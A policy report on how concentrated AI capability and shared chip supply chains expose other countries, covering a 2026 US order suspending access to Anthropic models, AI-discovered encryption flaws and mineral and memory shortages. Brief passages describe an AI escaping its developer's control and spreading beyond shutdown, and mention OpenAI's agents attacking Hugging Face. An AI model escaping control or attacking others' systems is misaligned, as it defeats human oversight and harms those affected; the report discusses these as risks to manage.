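Some harms could still spread faster than a well-prepared country could respond. Suppose someone releases a new pathogen, and cases double every four days. If nothing slows the spread, one case becomes more than 33 million in 100 days. Vaccine planners aim to develop a vaccine against a new disease within that time, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months. Masks, better ventilation and early detection would slow the spread and save many lives, but they couldn't undo the release.

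An AI system that escaped its developer's control could pose a similar problem if it spread faster than people could disconnect it. Separate networks and manual controls would limit the damage in one country, but that country's government could not shut down copies running elsewhere.

Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to be part of a "broad portfolio of defenses" that also includes making AI systems behave as intended. A Caribbean government can train an incident team and store protective equipment, but it can't inspect a laboratory in California or Shanghai. Its safety from harms that spread quickly depends heavily on the precautions taken there.

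## Does concentrated AI capability put other countries at risk?

Nearly all the laboratories whose precautions matter most to a Caribbean government are in the United States and China. For 2025, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States, 35 from China and 13 from all other countries. Computing power is more concentrated, with 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent in other countries.

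A standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, squares each holder's percentage share and adds up the results. For compute by country:

75² + 15² = 5,850

The last 10 per cent adds 100 to the sum of squared shares if one country has all of it, and almost nothing if dozens of countries split it. The sum would be 10,000 if one country had everything, and 5,000 if two countries had half each. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The same sum for notable models is about 4,100, plus at most 150 for the rest of the world. This is lower than the sum for hardware, mainly because China's share of the models is about twice its share of the hardware.

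These figures are rough. The compute shares match those that the research group Epoch AI published in April 2025. Epoch AI thought its dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and many owners keep their clusters secret, particularly in China. Still, the conclusion would hold even if the error were large. If China had twice as much compute as the dataset records, the American share would fall to 65 per cent and the index to about 4,900.

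The model counts have a different weakness. Epoch also keeps the best-known list of notable models, which it selects for reasons such as record test results, heavy citation or wide use. A small model on the list therefore counts as much as a frontier one. The balance can also shift quickly. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses Epoch's list, counted 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China in 2024.

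The index treats each country as a single owner. If five American companies each held 15 per cent of the compute and three Chinese companies each held 5 per cent, the score by company would be only about 1,200, which might not concern a customer worried about prices. The score by country is more useful to a customer worried about export orders, because the US government can give all five American companies the same order.

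The location of computing hardware also doesn't determine who owns it or who may use it. An American company's cluster in Norway counts as Norwegian compute, even if the company rents every chip to customers in California. A start-up in Nairobi may own no chips and still use a frontier model through a developer in San Francisco. Most countries depend on this kind of access, and they can lose it suddenly. In June 2026, the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. This would not have changed the index, because no chips moved or changed owners.

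### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

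American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens between colleagues in a Californian office. That is probably why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. Foreign customers get no warning of such a letter and no chance to object.

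Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Americans also lost access to the models because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Access then returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns to a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls on both models |
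| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide, while Anthropic and US officials discuss wider access to Mythos 5 |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gains access to Mythos 5 |

Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and didn't mention any change for Fable 5. American organisations on the list had waited two weeks, while ENISA waited about three months, mostly after the formal ban had ended. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic was still working with the US government on who else could join Glasswing, its restricted-access programme. A foreign agency could therefore remain without the model even when no export control applied.

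Being an ally made little difference at first. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the order made no exception for British nationals.

For most customers the damage was modest. Anthropic's other models kept running, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. A customer lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model for that time. A translation company would hardly have noticed, but a team using Mythos 5 to search a power company's software for security holes could have lost much more, particularly if attackers were searching the same software.

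The next interruption could be worse for foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers. In June, American businesses wanted the models back as much as European ones did, which gave the US government a reason to settle the matter quickly. It would have less reason to do so if only foreigners lost access.

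*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Constellation Research, the main lesson of the episode was that the US government has no set process for approving frontier models. Because officials decide case by case, a European hospital can't plan ahead as it could under a set rule, even one it disliked.

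### Who learned of the encryption flaws first

Concentration can also leave countries unequally defended against a shared danger. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and check that the bank is genuine. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, are safe only because certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. Microsoft can send out a fix for a bug in its software, but a weakness in the mathematics affects everyone who relies on the method, and they all have to replace it.

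On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, don't have these weaknesses.

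Three American agencies had already issued a public warning on 2 December, without naming the methods at risk (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Some outsiders knew more than the warning revealed. Matthew Prince, the head of the American internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and told people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected this and other early reactions.

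Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery through classified channels from its American partner, the National Security Agency (NSA). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to identify the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were for the NSA to answer.

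Suppose Brazil's central bank had no such channel. On 2 December it would have learned that something was wrong with some of the cryptography in use. It could have started replacing its systems that day, since the post-quantum standards are public and free. But it wouldn't have known which systems to replace first or how long a head start the US government had. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so nobody outside can work out the length of that head start.

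It is somewhat reassuring that the NCSC, which knows more than the public does, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for moving the highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, have brought forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That is more reassuring for bank customers than for foreign ministries, because other states are interested in ministries' messages.

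The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It also intercepts foreign communications, so it may have a use for the weaknesses it heard about early. Foreign governments have some reason to be suspicious, because in 2014 the American standards agency NIST withdrew a method of generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. No public evidence shows that the NSA has exploited the new discoveries, but other governments have to trust it not to do so.

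According to Constantin (2026), AI laboratories told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with more compute. If so, the country with three-quarters of known compute capacity would be best placed to break it.

Publishing everything at once would probably have been worse, because attackers would have read the details too and the world can't replace its encryption in a week. Anthropic has been more open when the risk was lower. In July it published improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Keeping the methods secret this time is defensible, but it is harder to defend warning countries in an order that depends on their intelligence ties with Washington.

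Shafi Goldwasser's essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) appeared a day before the joint statement, which cites it. Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest. She wants academic cryptographers to work with the laboratories and security agencies. Because academic cryptographers work in many countries, including them could spread expertise, and perhaps warnings, beyond America's closest allies.

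### Pressure without a cut-off

A government can use access as leverage without withdrawing it. The UN panel refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and suggests that better global access to compute would reduce it. Nothing public indicates that the US government wanted a concession from foreign governments in June, but the order showed every government that access could be cut off.

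Satellite imagery provides a clearer example of leverage. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, along with its access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme. Maxar, the American company that supplied the images, had no dispute with Ukraine. Within days of the suspension, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored its support.

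How well such a threat would work with AI depends on what substitutes the country has. Suppose a country taxes American technology companies, raising $200 million a year, and Washington threatens to cut off its access to frontier models unless it drops the tax. If losing the models would cost the country $50 million a month, a four-month cut-off would wipe out a year's revenue from the tax. If a good open-weight model reduced the loss to $10 million a month, that would take 20 months, so the country could hold out longer. A cut-off would also lose American developers the country's business and give their other customers a reason to look elsewhere.

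This makes leverage the most speculative harm from concentration for now. It will become more serious if governments and companies hand more of their work to AI agents, because switching to another model could then mean rebuilding and retesting whole systems.

### Depending on models that outsiders can't inspect

Even a country with uninterrupted access can't easily tell whether a closed model is safe. The UN panel found that frontier developers largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Some of the more promising checks require access to a model's inner workings. Researchers can train a program on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them that access.

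The British institute's work on Fable 5 shows that a foreign government can gain inside access, but only by invitation. Most governments would struggle to use that access because they lack the technical staff. In aviation, by contrast, independent assessment is routine, so an airline in Ghana doesn't have to rely only on the manufacturer's account of a new aircraft.

Much of this problem would remain if capability were less concentrated. Even if ten countries had frontier developers instead of two, Ghana still couldn't examine their closed models without permission. But concentration weakens buyers' bargaining power. A buyer with only two or three suppliers may have to accept terms that rule out inspection, which it could refuse if it had ten comparable suppliers to choose from.

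US government secrecy adds to the difficulty. Constantin cites an Axios report that NSA oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Those decisions may have made people in other countries safer, but if the government doesn't explain why it rejected a model, foreign regulators can't check whether a similar model in their own market has the same fault.

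### Fewer developers to watch

Concentration may also protect other countries, since a regulator can watch a few developers more closely than many. Suppose it takes 20 specialists to follow one frontier developer's work properly. A regulator would need 100 specialists to follow five developers, which a rich government could hire, but 1,000 to follow fifty, and there may not be that many people with the right skills outside the companies.

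The encryption case supports this argument. Two companies in the same country found dangerous weaknesses, reported them to the same government and kept the methods secret. If 20 laboratories in ten countries had found them, one might have published too early or sold its discovery to a spy agency. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the limits of this protection in their statement, noting that American laboratories are "not the only research labs".

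However, regulators won't necessarily supervise AI companies well just because there are few of them. OpenAI is among the most closely watched AI companies in the world, yet its agents still attacked Hugging Face in July. A regulator that depends on a few powerful companies for information may also become too sympathetic to them, a danger the UN panel calls regulatory capture. When most of the world uses a handful of models, one undetected flaw can also cause trouble in many countries at once.

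A stronger justification for restricted release is that it gives defenders time. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

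Countries that never use a restricted model can still benefit from it. If Cisco uses Mythos to find a security flaw in its routers and sends out a fix, a hospital in Kenya that installs the fix is safer too. Similarly, Whitehouse said that people whose devices update automatically would get post-quantum encryption without doing anything.

The benefit is much smaller for software that only one country uses. An American company with access to Mythos has little reason to examine a mobile payment system built in Nairobi, but criminals will have strong reason to once they get a comparable model. If the system's developers can't use the restricted model, the extra months do little to protect their customers.

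Restricted release can include such defenders without opening the model to everyone. A developer could admit the security teams behind essential foreign software and warn trusted cyber agencies in many countries on the same day. Each new recipient adds some risk of a leak, which limits how many there can be. That is a reason to choose recipients by what they protect and how well they keep secrets, and many of them will be outside the United States. The argument for having few developers doesn't require those developers to put their own country's organisations first.

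### Evidence that would favour each side

Waiting times are the easiest evidence to collect. The first American organisations waited two weeks for Mythos 5, while ENISA waited about three months. If ENISA and a dozen other foreign agencies got the next restricted model in the same week as American ones, the worry about access would be much weaker. Another long gap would strengthen it, particularly if countries regained access in order of their political closeness to Washington.

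The concern about unequal defence is hard to assess without knowing when each government learned of the encryption weaknesses and what it learned. The companies could publish those dates once most systems have moved to the new standards. If other governments learned soon after the United States did, that would support the present arrangement. An attack on a foreign network through a flaw that American agencies had known about for months would be strong evidence against it.

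The US government would be using access as leverage if it attached unrelated conditions, such as a change in a country's tax or data law. Demanding better security at a foreign data centre wouldn't count, because that addresses the same risk as the restriction.

Those who think a few developers are easier to oversee need to show that supervisors catch problems before outsiders do. If the NSA rejected models for good reasons, a summary of the faults it found would help their case, even with the sensitive details removed. More incidents like the July attack would weaken that case. Developers could publish how many software vulnerabilities their trusted testers found, how many were fixed before the wider release, and how many of the fixes reached users abroad. If many were fixed but few of the fixes reached users abroad, restricted release would have given extra time mainly to the developer's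 own country.

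## How dangerous is dependence on a shared supply chain?

After the US government cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, most foreign customers could switch to another model the same day, but nobody could replace the factories and mines behind those models that quickly. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that a small number of countries control critical inputs for AI chips, and governments elsewhere have no authority over those inputs.

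### Seven steps to a working model

The table follows the supply chain from factory equipment to the finished model. The replacement times are rough estimates for a customer with plenty of money.

| Step | Main suppliers and share | Location | Time to replace | Governments that could stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, all of the machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands | 10 years or more | Netherlands, United States |
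| Leading-edge manufacture | TSMC, over 90% | Mostly Taiwan | 3–5 years for one factory, decades for the industry around it | Taiwan, United States, and China by blockade |
| Chip design | Nvidia, 60–90% of AI chips | California | 1–3 years | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Mostly South Korea | About a year to switch, 2–4 years to build a factory | South Korea, United States |
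| Critical minerals | Chinese refiners, about 99% of new gallium and 90% of refined rare earths | China | 2–10 years | China |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about 60% together | Worldwide, under American owners | Months to 2 years | United States and the host country |
| Model access | A few developers, mostly American | Mostly the United States | Days to months | United States |

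TSMC's share comes from *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). The memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Estimates of Nvidia's share vary mainly because some analysts leave out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

A supplier can be hard to replace without its loss causing immediate harm. ASML needed about two decades to develop its most advanced machines, and no other company sells anything similar. But if the Dutch government stopped all deliveries, the machines already in factories would keep printing chips as long as ASML's engineers maintained them, and the shortage would build up over a year or two. The harm would come sooner if TSMC's factories closed, because customers would run through their stocks within weeks or months.

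Samsung and Intel can also make advanced processors, so, as the technology site Silicon Canals points out, TSMC's share of advanced chip revenue doesn't prove that only TSMC can. But a chip designer switching to either one would have to adapt its design to that company's production methods, and neither could take over most of TSMC's orders. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States could develop advantages like Taiwan's but would probably need decades.

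In 2025 the tightest constraint in the supply chain was packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory on one base. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the capacity of TSMC's main packaging process and over 90 per cent of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. If TSMC lost a tenth of its leading-edge die production, AI companies could probably outbid phone makers for the rest, but after a similar loss of packaging capacity they would have hardly any other buyers to outbid.

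### The odds with one supplier and with two

Suppose a chain has five steps with one supplier each, and each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of a serious interruption in any year. The numbers are invented, but they show how small risks add up. The chain runs without interruption only if all five suppliers do, so the chance of trouble is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Now add a second supplier at every step, able to take over the whole order. If the two are fully independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. For the whole chain:

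1 − 0.9996⁵ ≈ 0.2%

A single event can close two suppliers in the same earthquake or conflict zone. If half of each supplier's risk comes from such events, the chance of losing both is about 1 per cent at each step and about 5 per cent for the chain. The extra factories then remove only half the risk, though they cost as much as independent ones would.

| Suppliers at each step | Chance of interruption in one year | Chance in ten years |
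|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 64% |
| Two, with half the risk shared | 5% | 40% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.2% | 2% |

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their high-bandwidth memory within a couple of hours' drive of each other in South Korea. TSMC has new factories in Arizona, but its packaging plant there will start trial production in 2028 at the earliest, according to the website PolicyRisk, which cites the research firm TrendForce. Until then, an AI chip that TSMC makes in Arizona will usually have to go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use it.

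Earthquakes have so far done less damage than the example assumes. TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours of the April 2024 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. A blockade would be much harder to recover from. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so even undamaged factories would stop when the power ran out.

A second supplier, even a nearby one, helps when only one company has a problem. TrendForce said in June 2026 that SK Hynix had problems with the data signals in HBM4, its newest high-bandwidth memory, which delayed approval by customers. Samsung had been shipping its own version since February, and its market share had already risen from 21 to 33 per cent in one quarter, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the next quarter.

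### China's minerals and a two-month extension

The Chinese government tightened its controls on mineral exports in steps. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024, then banned sales of all three to the United States that December. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. ABC News reports that the rare-earth controls cut supplies to other countries as well as to the United States. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of rare-earth magnets.

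None of this stopped Nvidia's production, because AI processors are made mostly of silicon. Gallium is used in power electronics and the lasers that carry data between servers, and germanium is used in optical fibre, so a long ban would affect the equipment around the processors first. Some material also still reached the United States despite the ban on sales there. In the five months after the ban began, American companies imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico than in almost the whole of the previous three years, and much of it probably came from China.

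China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The suspension was due to lapse on 27 November 2026, eleven days after Washington filed its new rule on chips for Chinese customers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the rule, according to China Money Network. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stays in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The article quotes a Chinese researcher who calls the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

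Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) cites analysts who say that the suspension's new end date roughly matches the deadline for the two governments to renew their truce, 10 January. That probably explains why the ministry extended the suspension by two months instead of another year. Two months gives American manufacturers time to stockpile minerals, but it is too short to open a gallium refinery.

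Suspending an export control doesn't immediately restore trade. In September 2026, more than ten months into the US-China truce, the White House said it was still working with China so that rare-earth shipments would "return to appropriate levels".

### Did the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reach chip factories?

Chipmakers use helium to draw heat away from silicon wafers, and Qatar normally produces about 30 per cent of the world's supply. In March 2026 Iran struck a Qatari gas facility, and the war effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium. Seven months later the world was still short of helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

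Taiwan looked badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). But in November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she hadn't heard of any company closing a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a manufacturer in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. SK Hynix had said early in the war that it held enough stock.

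Recycling probably explains much of this. Taiwan's big chipmakers recover 80 to 90 per cent of their helium, according to 三立新聞網's *美將氦氣列為關鍵材料 恐收緊出口！台灣「1技術」免驚*. For example, a factory that used 100 units a month and recovered 85 would have to buy only 15, so a reserve of 90 units would last six months with no deliveries. Without recycling, the same reserve would last 27 days.

The war did affect prices and trade routes. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 per cent from July (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026). On 10 July, China temporarily banned helium exports, which Hsiao thought could tighten the world market further (*China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, 2026). By then, the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according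 to customs data (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

Taiwan got nearly 60 per cent of its helium from the United States in the first half of 2026, so it has mostly replaced one large supplier with another. Wang (2026) warned of this in July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). The Taiwanese press worried that export limits might follow, although the listing itself imposes no restrictions.

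### A shortage with every factory running

In 2026, data centres wanted more memory than the world's factories could make, even without a war, accident or export ban to disrupt supply. Global revenue from DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers, rose 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew only about 4 per cent. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 88 per cent of the revenue. These figures come from Counterpoint Research, as reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

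AI is straining the supply of ordinary memory as well as the special memory in AI processors, because AI agents also need ordinary processors to run the software they operate, and those processors use ordinary memory. North American cloud companies signed multi-year supply contracts and then placed extra orders, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for flash storage.

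People who buy cheap phones are paying for much of this. In December, the market researcher IDC forecast that phone makers would ship 953 million smartphones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects the average price to rise 28.7 per cent in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682. It expects iPhone shipments to fall by less than 3 per cent in 2027 and Android shipments by almost 16 per cent.

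Some of the rise in the average phone price comes from cheap phones disappearing, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). If a shop sells one phone for $150 and another for $750, the average is $450. When it stops stocking the cheaper one, the average rises to $750, though neither price has changed. IDC expects the industry to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

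In February, IDC expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and phone sales to recover slightly that year (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026). It expected the steepest fall in sales in 2026 to be in the Middle East and Africa. By December, IDC expected no relief before the second half of 2028. The big new memory factories won't open until that year.

For many people in Nairobi or Dhaka, a cheap phone is the only way to reach an AI system. If that phone costs $50 more because of data centres in Texas, the Kenyan and Bangladeshi governments can do little about it, and no company has broken a law. The calculation with five suppliers also leaves out this risk. None of the three large memory suppliers failed, but buyers cannot switch to a supplier that has no spare capacity.

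### Fifteen hours in northern Virginia

On 20 October 2025, two automated programs in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia tried to update the same internet address record at nearly the same time. One deleted the entry the other had just made, so other systems could no longer find an important database service. Amazon's engineers restored the record in about three hours, but the knock-on failures took some 15 hours to clear. The fault interrupted Snapchat and Signal and kept some customers of British banks out of their accounts.

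British banks could have prepared for the fault, even though they could not have repaired it. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change took down many of Microsoft's cloud services for about eight hours. A bank able to move its systems between the two companies could have stayed open through both outages, which fell on different days. Few banks can do this, because it means paying for two sets of systems and keeping their data identical.

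Some dependence is hard to see. A bank might buy its payment software, fraud checks and customer chatbot from three companies in three countries. If all three companies rent servers from Amazon in northern Virginia, one fault there can stop all three services. The bank may have no contract with Amazon and may not know where its suppliers' servers are.

### Does dependence restrain governments or tempt them?

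An old hope about trade is that governments won't attack a partner they need. In Taiwan's case, people call this the "silicon shield". The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield by deepening America's interest in Taiwan's security. China would suffer from a war too. A 2022 report for the American chip industry estimated that a blockade could cut American output by 11 per cent and Chinese output by 16 per cent, according to the investor site Finviz, which cites The New York Times.

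The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion. China's exporters would lose far less, because the world market in both metals is small. Chinese pressure over mineral exports worked at least partly, since in the truce of November 2025 the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

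Dependence on a shared supply chain restrains a government that would itself suffer badly from a break, but invites coercion when the other side would suffer nearly all of the harm. Taiwan's chips seem to be an example of the first and gallium of the second. Knowing only that countries are interdependent is therefore of little use in predicting what a government will do.

China's behaviour in November 2026 fits either account. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls", and the ministry did hold back. But an extension of only two months also lets China use the threat again in the next round of talks. If the ministry lets the ban return in January to win a concession on chips, the coercion account will look much stronger.

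If the United States built enough factories to make all its own chips, it would be less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, but it would also have less economic reason to prevent one. Taiwan would lose protection as well as business, and semiconductors make up about a fifth of its economy, according to DW. This is a distant worry, because the United States would need decades to match Taiwan's industry.

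Most countries have no protection against losing their supply of chips. Kenya, for example, depends on other countries for them but doesn't control any step in the supply chain that it could threaten to close. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off Kenya's supply whether or not Kenya had taken a side.

### Stockpiles, second sources and agreements

Stockpiles work best for materials that are compact and keep well. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year, which would fit in one lorry. Helium is much harder to store, because liquid helium slowly boils away and large amounts of the gas have to be kept in suitable underground rock. The US government had an underground helium reserve for decades and sold it in 2024, two years before the war in the Gulf. China is now taking steps to build one.

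Developing a second source takes longer but can protect a country permanently. After China held back rare earth exports during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut its reliance on Chinese supplies from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade. Chinese refiners can also undercut new producers, so in July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the American company MP Materials a minimum price for its rare earths for ten years. Taxpayers will pay the difference whenever the market price is lower.

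Neither remedy helps much with memory in the short run. A factory that a government subsidises today would open after the worst is over, if IDC's forecast is right. Large buyers have protected themselves with long contracts, and about half of all DRAM purchases now have a price ceiling, according to 박. Smaller phone makers and their customers are more likely to pay the full market price.

Allied governments can share the expense of spare capacity. But the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, isn't binding, and members will learn its value only during a shortage. In March 2021, when Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia, a friendly country that had ordered them.

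The International Energy Agency has a firmer arrangement for oil. Members that are net importers must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and members can agree to release stocks together. A similar arrangement could work for gallium or germanium. Stockpiling makes less sense for AI chips, which lose much of their value in a few years. Allies could still agree on which hospitals and power companies would get the remaining supply first.

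An early-warning exchange is cheaper than any of these and could include rival countries. The G20 set one up for food in 2011, after two surges in grain prices. Its members, including the United States and China, share figures on stocks and harvests of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which makes panic buying less likely after a poor harvest. An exchange for chip inputs could track helium stocks, mineral licences and delivery times for memory chips. Manufacturers would resist, because customers who know that a factory is running at half capacity will demand a discount. The exchange could publish only totals for each material, if each total covered enough companies to hide any one company's figures.

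Such warnings can also backfire. If officials warn that gallium may run short in three months, manufacturers will immediately order more. The exchange would need to come with some agreement on restraint, or at least stocks large enough that buyers don't feel they have to rush.

### What financial regulators already monitor

Financial regulators have gone further than most in tracing hidden technology suppliers. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies. In December 2023 it published a set of tools for managing outside suppliers. A bank lists the services it couldn't operate without, identifies the companies behind them, and plans how it would keep operating or switch suppliers. Regulators can then combine the lists to find risks that no single bank could see. For example, they might find that 40 of a country's 50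 largest banks need the same cloud region.

The board applied the same thinking to AI in November 2024, when it warned that banks' reliance on a few providers of chips, cloud services and models could threaten financial stability. Its follow-up in October 2025 proposed indicators for monitoring this reliance, and found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring it and lacked good data. The board has also designed a common format for reporting technical failures, so that a bank working in six countries can report an outage the same way in each. That should help regulators notice sooner that they are dealing with the same fault.

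The board can't inspect Amazon or order a bank to change supplier. Its members have to do that under their own laws, and the European Union has started. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology companies, including the local arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector. They can now inspect those companies and fine one that refuses to cooperate.

Inspection may prevent a badly designed update from closing a bank for 15 hours, but it wouldn't help if the US government ordered a cloud company to stop serving a country or if TSMC's factories stopped production. A bank's plan to move to another provider is also of little use if every other bank has the same plan. Regulators could test for this by adding up the spare capacity all the plans rely on and comparing it with what the remaining providers have. Hospitals and power companies need the same test,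 but no international body with comparable access to their records does it for them.

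## How long can a dangerous capability be kept from spreading?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the preview of its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with a similar ability. A dangerous capability can thus reach new owners within months, while the customers of a closed chip factory may wait years for a replacement.

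### Five ways a capability gets out

| Route | What spreads | Who could slow it | Where they usually are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The model itself | The developer and its government | China and the United States |
| Independent rediscovery | The same ability in another model | Governments that control chips, and researchers who hold back their methods | The United States and its chipmaking allies, and wherever the researchers work |
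| Training on another model's outputs | Part of the ability | The developer of the copied model | Mostly the United States |
| Theft of weights | The model itself | The developer, its cloud provider and its government's security agencies | Mostly the United States |
| Resold access | Use of the model until the developer notices | The developer, payment companies, and police where the reseller works | Several countries |

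To protect hospitals, the US government can regulate most of the developers in the table, while the Portuguese government can regulate almost none of them. Portuguese police might still catch a local reseller.

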